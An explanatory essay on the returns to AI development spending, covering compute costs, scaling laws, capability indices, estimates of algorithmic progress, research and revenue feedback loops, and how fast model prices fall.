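# Returns to AI development effort and how capability gains feed back into training investment

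## What goes into developing an AI model, and what counts as a return?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend money on computing power, data and researchers, and get more capable AI models in return. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Economists treat such spending as an investment and ask how much the last dollar added. The answer is more complicated for AI because a model can do part of the work of developing its successor, as well as earn the money that funds it.

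### From the first experiment to deployment

Work on a model begins long before the training run that produces it. Researchers test ideas, such as a change in the network's design or a new mixture of data, in small models and then in larger ones, because many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. This testing takes researchers' time and a great deal of *compute*, the field's word for calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Experimental compute* is the compute used for research runs whose results do not go directly into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also count complete models that developers train but never release.

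Researchers now also have existing AI models write code for their experiments. Running a trained model takes *inference compute*, so inference is an input to research as well as a cost of serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on what developers spend on it.

Developing a model also takes data. Developers collect text, code and images, filter out poor material, buy examples from suppliers, and use existing models to generate synthetic data, which also takes inference compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending is in the billions of dollars.

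In the main training run, or pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text over and over, and a program adjusts the numbers inside it (its weights) so that the predictions improve. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ran between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The total calculation that goes into training one model is its *training compute*. Denain and Wu turn it into dollars as follows:

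cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, which is 15 to 35 per cent in their assumptions for pre-training. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 each.

Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, and the compute this uses also counts as training compute. The model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts practice tasks, and a program strengthens whatever led to a high score. These practice tasks are also a costly form of data. After deployment, each answer to a customer uses inference compute.

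The cost of training a model usually refers to the final run, including pre-training and post-training, which is the smaller part of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. Inference cost another $1.8 billion. These figures are based on investor documents that journalists saw, and partly on projections. Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese developers to estimate that final runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. These are shares of dollars spent. Experiments may account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

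Counting different inputs can lead to opposite conclusions about returns. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI trained it with less compute. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Marginal return, average return and elasticity

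If output is the square root of input, 100 units of input give 10 units of output and 400 units give 20, so quadrupling the input doubles the output. The *average return* is output divided by input, which falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The *marginal return* is the extra output from one more unit of input, which falls from about 0.05 for the 101st unit to about 0.025 for the 401st. Returns diminish when the marginal return falls as one input grows and the others stay fixed.

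*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In the square-root example, one per cent more input gives about half a per cent more output at any starting level, so the elasticity stays at 0.5 even as the marginal and average returns shrink. For any output of the form input^a, the elasticity is the exponent a, as Cunningham and colleagues set out. It also equals the marginal return divided by the average return, here 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. Because elasticity has no units, it can be compared across inputs as different as chips and salaries.

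A *stock* is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the chips in a data centre or the training methods a company's researchers know. A *flow* is a quantity per unit of time, such as the chips a company buys or the new training methods its researchers find in a year. Doubling the research staff might double the flow of new methods, but it would not double the stock, which includes the work of all earlier years.

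"The return to AI development" can mean capability per unit of input, research progress per unit of effort, or income per dollar. Each is measured differently, and one can rise without the others rising.

### Capability per unit of input

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because soon all the leading models score close to 100 per cent. To compare models across years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

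score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73 per cent and a model three units above it scores 95 per cent, beyond which further gains in capability barely raise the score. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α together to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts two models on a common scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, which makes it suitable for studying returns, because any relation it shows between compute and capability was not built in.

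The published ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't make GPT-5 15 per cent more capable, and an elasticity of the raw ECI means little. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so that each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. The size of their elasticity depends on that convention. It is often simpler to state how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

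A single number can capture much of a model's capability, but not all of it. Benchmark results agree to a surprising extent. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the remaining dimension after the Claude models, which show it most and which Ho and colleagues describe as strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. A specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

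The index also leaves out speed and price, leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and relies on artificial benchmarks. Developers can inflate their scores by training towards particular tests. The index values shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the statistical model with new data.

Equal gains on the ECI are meant to be equally impressive, but they may not be equally useful. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes in half of attempts. Steady growth in points can therefore mean exponential growth in time horizon, which matters more to an employer, so whether returns appear to diminish depends partly on the measure used.

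### Research progress per unit of effort

Better methods raise capability without more training compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when developers can get the same result with half the compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times the training compute with methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Matching the result with the older methods would take thirty times the original compute.

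Measured "algorithmic" progress includes gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of it. Some of the progress also comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capability but doesn't give access to a higher level.

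The proportion of compute that a new method saves can also vary with the scale of training. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. The saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Where efficiency depends on scale, multiplying it by training compute gives only an approximation.

Research effort combines human work, compute for experiments, and AI models that do research tasks. The *returns to research effort*, usually written r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, the square-root case again, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

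### Income per dollar

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, shows more about this return than outsiders can usually see. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

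This is an average return. It divides all revenue by all compute spending, including spending on models not yet released to customers. Comparing the first halves of the two years gives a figure closer to a marginal return. Revenue grew by $15.1 billion and compute spending by $6.6 billion, or about $2.30 of extra revenue per extra dollar spent on compute. But this still attributes sales that depend on earlier research to the year's spending. The accounts don't show how much one more dollar would have earned with everything else the same.

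### The research loop and the money loop

A better model can help improve its successor in two ways. One is the research loop, in which AI does AI research. The model writes code, runs experiments or proposes ideas, which makes algorithmic efficiency rise faster. The same training compute then produces a still better model, which researchers also put to work. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term covers. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, points out that some writers use it for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for growth that speeds up or that needs no humans. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

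In the money loop, a better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the developer spends on compute, data and staff for the next model. This loop would work even if AI were useless for research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, investors have so far mattered more than customers, since most of the developers' budgets are financed on expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised, of which it still has $131 billion. The money can also support the research loop by buying compute for experiments and inference compute for AI-driven research.

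Both loops can run despite diminishing returns. Diminishing returns mean that each additional unit of input yields a smaller gain, whereas a loop changes how many units there are. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If effort per month stays constant and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third takes 27.

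Each doubling may also raise the amount of research done per month, because better AI does some of it. If research output rises by a factor of 1.2 each time, the intervals are 12, 15 and about 19 months, so progress still slows despite the feedback. With a factor of 1.5, a doubling arrives every 12 months. With a factor of 2, the intervals shrink to 12, 9 and about 7 months. Ideas become harder to find at the same rate in all three cases. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three outcomes, which are growth that fizzles out, steady exponential growth that depends on an exact balance, and self-sustaining acceleration. They add that a feedback loop can move from one outcome to another, because the strength of the feedback may change as AI improves.

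Whether revenue can keep funding gains in capability depends on how much more the next gain costs compared with how much more money the last one brought in. A developer whose costs triple with each generation can keep funding itself if its revenue also triples, but otherwise needs investors to cover the gap.

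## How much capability do more compute, data and research buy?

The cost of further capability gains is easiest to estimate for pre-training, because researchers have measured how a model's prediction error falls as training is scaled up. They call this relation a *scaling law*. A developer can fit one to a series of small training runs and use it to predict the result of a much larger run before paying for it.

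### Prediction error and the Chinchilla formula

The usual measure of error is the *loss*. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, and it takes its name from their model Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, restate it with these constants:

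loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must train on less text. Loss is lowest with about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP, and with about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens at 10²⁵ FLOP.

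With the best split of compute between model size and training data, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above 1.69) is proportional to compute^−0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^−0.154, or about 0.70, which is a 30 per cent reduction.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.139 | |
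| 10²³ | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.799 | 0.046 |

The step to 10²⁶ FLOP takes a thousand times as much additional compute as the step to 10²³ but reduces the loss by about a third as much.

Increasing only one input works less well. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.81 if trained on 4 trillion tokens, so a shortage of data could matter.

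The exact rate of decline depends on the text and on how researchers divide it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their small models, which means that a tenfold increase removes only about 19 per cent of the avoidable error. Developers also deliberately depart from the formula's best split. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as the formula recommends for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

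### Why the same returns look steady on the ECI

Cunningham and colleagues report that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute across the models in Epoch AI's data. Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds about 15. The relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of compute has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude.

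This is compatible with the shrinking gains in the table. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the avoidable error and adds the same 15 points. A small fall in average loss can also come with a large improvement in usefulness, since a few hard tokens may determine whether a proof or program is correct.

The gains also look steady because compute is measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding 10²⁴ FLOP to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP adds about 0.6 points, while adding the same amount to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP adds less than 0.07. At the earlier example's price of $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, increasing compute to 10²⁶ FLOP adds 15 points and costs about $200 million more. The next 15 points cost a further $2 billion or so.

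Loss is the right scale for engineers choosing a model's size or comparing two methods on the same text. It is unsuitable when the training text changes, so Patel and Han compared their models by test scores. The ECI is better for comparing models from different developers and years. Someone setting a budget needs points per dollar, which fall about tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

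At the earlier rate of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the 15 points from ten times the compute correspond to tasks eight times as long. Measured by task length, returns are nearly proportional to compute, but task length doesn't measure what the longer tasks are worth to a developer.

The 6.5 may overstate the effect of compute. Larger models also tend to be newer and to use better methods, so a slope fitted across models can include gains that came from research.

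### Returns to reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement has come after pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, only 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI raised its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two such models, o1 and o3.

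Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute are small relative to total training compute only at first. For a model like R1-Zero, the first would raise the total by about a third, and the second would bring reinforcement learning compute to almost four times pre-training compute.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure what this kind of training buys. In most of their runs, a model with 8 billion parameters practised mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

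pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. In an invented example, the model starts at 30 per cent, the ceiling is 61 per cent and B is 1. At a tenth of C_mid, the pass rate is about 33 per cent. Three successive tenfold increases in compute raise it to 45.5, 58 and 61 per cent. The first two add about 13 points each, and the third adds fewer than 3.

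The ceiling varied with the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. A better way of keeping the chips busy mostly made the model approach its ceiling faster. Some methods that led at low compute fell behind at high compute, so a small-scale comparison could have picked the wrong one. The curve was predictable for a stable method, however. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and the forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000.

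*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the observed data almost perfectly, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and most training runs are too small to reach the flat part. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Neither law is therefore much help in predicting the result of using ten times as much compute.

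No pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the straight line must eventually flatten. But both laws describe a fixed starting model trained on a fixed set of problems. A developer could begin a new curve by using harder problems or a stronger starting model.

Most of the evidence that would settle this question is unpublished. Cunningham and colleagues describe scaling laws for reinforcement learning as largely unpublished and ask developers to disclose how much compute they use after pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, also found few earlier studies. Published work on language models mainly uses modest-sized models and tasks whose answers a program can check. No one outside the AI companies knows whether the same scaling laws hold for the largest models on long, open-ended work.

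Ho and Berg (2025) roughly estimated that the change to reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have. The estimate doesn't account for the much greater inference compute these models use per answer.

### Inferring algorithmic progress from what compute leaves unexplained

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency as a *residual*, the part of a gain that growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists infer productivity growth the same way, from output that additional workers and machines don't account for.

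Suppose a new model scores 15 ECI points more than one from a year earlier and used three times the training compute. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, the tripling accounts for about 7 points. Gaining the other 8 or so from compute alone would have required a further 3.4-fold increase, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.4-fold. If the developer actually used six times the compute, the estimate falls to 1.7-fold. Because the estimate is a residual, it includes every error in the compute figures, along with the effects of better data, distillation and training towards the tests.

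Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and estimated that algorithmic progress in pre-training was a factor of 3 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.5 a year for all of training from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), but an Epoch AI table lists that study's estimate as 3 and classifies it as mostly about pre-training. Aaron Scher (2025) chose a level of capability, tracked the least compute models needed to reach it over time, and got a median estimate of 16 a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave 10 a year as his best guess with post-training included.

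| Estimate | Factor per year | Range | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 or 3.5 | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues' ECI study, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 | 2 to 200 | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |

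The ranges for Scher and for Anson Ho's 2026 guess are 80 per cent intervals. The others are 95 per cent intervals or cover the spread between model families.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study used success at predicting text, while later ones used benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. Since developers rarely disclose post-training compute, a study can count the gain but miss some of the compute behind it, which makes the residual too large. Distilled models can also inflate the residual when researchers leave out the compute that went into the larger model they were distilled from.

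Estimates also depend on the method. In the study that introduced the ECI, Ho and colleagues analysed the data in three ways and found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6, 10 or 20 a year. Tracking a single level of capability can leave only a handful of models to compare, which can produce implausible estimates. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

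Statistical models avoid such absurdities by making assumptions, which can be wrong in other ways. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that developers with more compute may also have better methods, in which case the fit cannot separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Anson Ho, a co-author of the study, accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

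Simpler comparisons tend to support the lower estimates. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general-knowledge test, and Epoch AI derives a factor of 2 to 5 a year from that comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study of prices that found a factor of about 3 a year for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

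The evidence therefore supports a factor of 2 to 5 reasonably well for pre-training, but the case for 10 depends on post-training, where the public data are poorest.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training data. He also credits data for part of the success of reinforcement learning, since models had to be good enough to solve some practice problems before they could learn from the rewards.

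Patel and Han took a published set of pre-training methods and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of up to 12, while switching from the 2019 methods to the 2025 methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

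Together, the two savings came to a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with 44-fold if each had kept its full effect. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall with changes to network design and training. The combined saving was 7.9-fold, while the product of the individual savings was 21.7-fold. Multiplying the savings from separately tested ideas can therefore exaggerate what research has achieved.

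Patel and Han give several reasons why their 1.57 is well below 3. They used only public methods and text, left out newly collected and synthetic data, and trained small models. Larger models may gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. Many design changes also made large runs possible by preventing failures, and this benefit doesn't appear at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

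### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

The saving from a new method can grow with the size of the run, as in the earlier comparison of a Transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues ran that experiment and found that avoidable loss fell as compute^−0.093 for the Transformer and as compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

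Most of the changes to the Transformer since 2017 had little effect on the scaling exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089.

The Chinchilla formula brought another gain that grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling law, from 2020, recommended using most additional compute for larger models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to Chinchilla's split cut the compute needed 3.7-fold at about 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023, and would cut it about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

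They estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.1 a year. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers and adopting Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold, a factor of about 1.3 a year.

These totals are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed only about 20 per cent of algorithmic gains to the Transformer and saw no clear slowdown after its release. Still, the difference in slopes was measured directly in experiments, and a study that assumes the same saving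 at every scale cannot detect such a difference.

Gundlach and colleagues may even understate the effect, because they assumed a fixed twofold compute saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which that saving also grows with compute, to 7-fold or more. Data filtering, by contrast, may lose its benefit in very large runs. For reinforcement learning, Forethought found suggestive evidence of dependence on scale but no clean measurement.

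All of this weakens the idea of effective compute, which treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues show the difficulty with two formulas, in which A stands for algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under the first formula, tripling algorithm quality (A) always triples capability. Under the second, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute (T) to exploit them. Suppose A is 300 and T is 100. Under the second formula, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and better algorithms alone would not raise it. If the developer triples compute to 300, capability rises ninefold to 90,000. An analyst who assumes the first formula would attribute a threefold gain to compute and the remaining threefold gain to better algorithms, although the algorithms didn't change.

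The second formula is deliberately extreme, but the same mistake can occur in milder forms. Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers with the twofold saving held constant.

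In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that effective compute obscures dependence on scale, and that research may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. They keep it as a useful approximation. This is reasonable for describing years in which compute and algorithms improved together, but much less safe for predicting what research would achieve with training compute held fixed.

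Past dependence on scale may not settle that question either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. If the supply of compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

### Checking the estimates against the ECI

Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 about 13 months earlier, or close to 16 points a year.

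At 6.5 points per natural-log unit, a rise of 14 to 16 points a year requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 8.6 to 11.7 a year. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. If that rate continued, algorithms and data supplied the remaining factor of 1.7 to 2.9. An estimate of 3 or 3.5 for the contribution of algorithms and data would imply a rise of 16 to 19 points a year, slightly more than the actual 14 to 16, and an estimate of 10 would imply 24 or 25.

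A factor of 10 yields 15 points on its own, so it fits if training compute hardly grew, which is possible for part of the period. Anson Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and GPT-5 fits that description. Reliable compute figures for models since 2024 are scarce, so the ECI constrains the combined growth much better than each source's share of it.

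The result is also sensitive to the slope. If the true effect of compute is 5 points per logarithmic unit, and the other 1.5 of the 6.5 points come from better methods in newer models, the contribution of algorithms and data rises to a factor of 3 to 6 a year, even with training compute growing at its long-run rate.

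## What is a capability gain worth to the company that makes it?

A developer earns back the cost of a better model by running it for customers. How much it earns depends on how many people use the model, the margin on each use, and how soon something better or cheaper replaces it.

### One training run, many copies

A developer pays once to train a model and can then copy its weights at almost no cost, whereas a manufacturer has to build each additional machine and an employer has to train or hire each additional skilled worker. According to Epoch AI, running a copy takes only a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. A development cost of $1 billion works out to $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million.

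An improvement also reaches every copy of the model at once. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months in which GPT-5 was its main model. A gain that let OpenAI charge 1 per cent more for the same use would have brought in about $60 million over those months. A company with a hundredth of the sales would have brought in about $600,000 from the same research.

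Epoch AI argues from this that doubling compute can more than double output. The argument rests on two assumptions. With the same model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and does twice the work. And developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, so that x times the training compute lets a model do the same work with x^c times less inference compute. They already do this when they train a small model on extra text. They do the reverse when they have a weaker model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Together the assumptions give

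output ∝ I × T^c

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for each. Doubling inference compute doubles output. If c is 1, doubling training compute also doubles output, because each task now takes half as much inference compute. Doubling both quadruples it. If c is 0.5, doubling both raises output only 2.8-fold.

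The methods for trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, usually work over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that this is enough as long as the two grow roughly in proportion. It acknowledges that the argument fails once more training no longer improves the model at the task.

### Falling prices and limited demand

Output in this formula means work done, and Epoch AI leaves out the effect of extra output on prices. To sell four times as much work, developers may have to charge less for it. The effect on revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is 2, customers buy four times as much at half the price, so revenue doubles along with the compute bill. If it is 1, the price has to fall to a quarter, and revenue stays the same although the bill has doubled.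 Revenue grows at least as fast as the compute bill only if the elasticity is at least (1 + c) ÷ c, which is 2 when c is 1 and 3 when c is 0.5.

Sales figures alone don't reveal this elasticity. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly while a given capability became cheaper, as it would if demand were elastic. But people were also discovering the products and finding new uses for them, which would have raised sales even at unchanged prices. Investors partly subsidise today's low prices, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), so current sales may overstate what customers would buy at prices that covered all costs.

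Demand has a good deal of room to grow if models can do the work. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a human would cost. Since they fail half of those tasks, an employer also has to pay for checking and rework. Supply is growing too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the chips under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

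Many of those agents may not yet be good enough to hire. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organization's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. More copies of such a model won't win a customer who needs the whole job done, but a more capable model might. A capability gain can therefore be worth far more when it makes a model good enough for a new kind of work than when it slightly improves work the model already does.

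### How long a lead lasts

Unlike machines, a model's weights don't wear out with use. GPT-4 would answer a question as well today as it did in 2023, but it has lost its value through *obsolescence*, because better and cheaper models have appeared.

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which covers the same analysis, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

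Seven weeks is too short an estimate of how long a model earns money. Developers often overtake their own models, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Some leads are also too small for customers to notice. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 1.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but each score's uncertainty interval is more than 9 points wide. Business customers may also stay longer because they have signed contracts or built software around one model.

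Open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, put more direct pressure on prices. Many companies can offer the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

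### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Published estimates of this price decline range from 40 per cent a year to a factor of 13 or more. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of completing a task fell by a factor of 13 a year.

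| Measure | Fall per year | Equivalent fall per month |
|---|---|---|
| List price of models already on sale (Zhu) | 7% | 0.6% |
| Price per token at equal capability (Zhu) | 40% | 4% |
| Cost of reaching a benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold to 10-fold | 13 to 17% |
| Cost of completing a task (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 19% |

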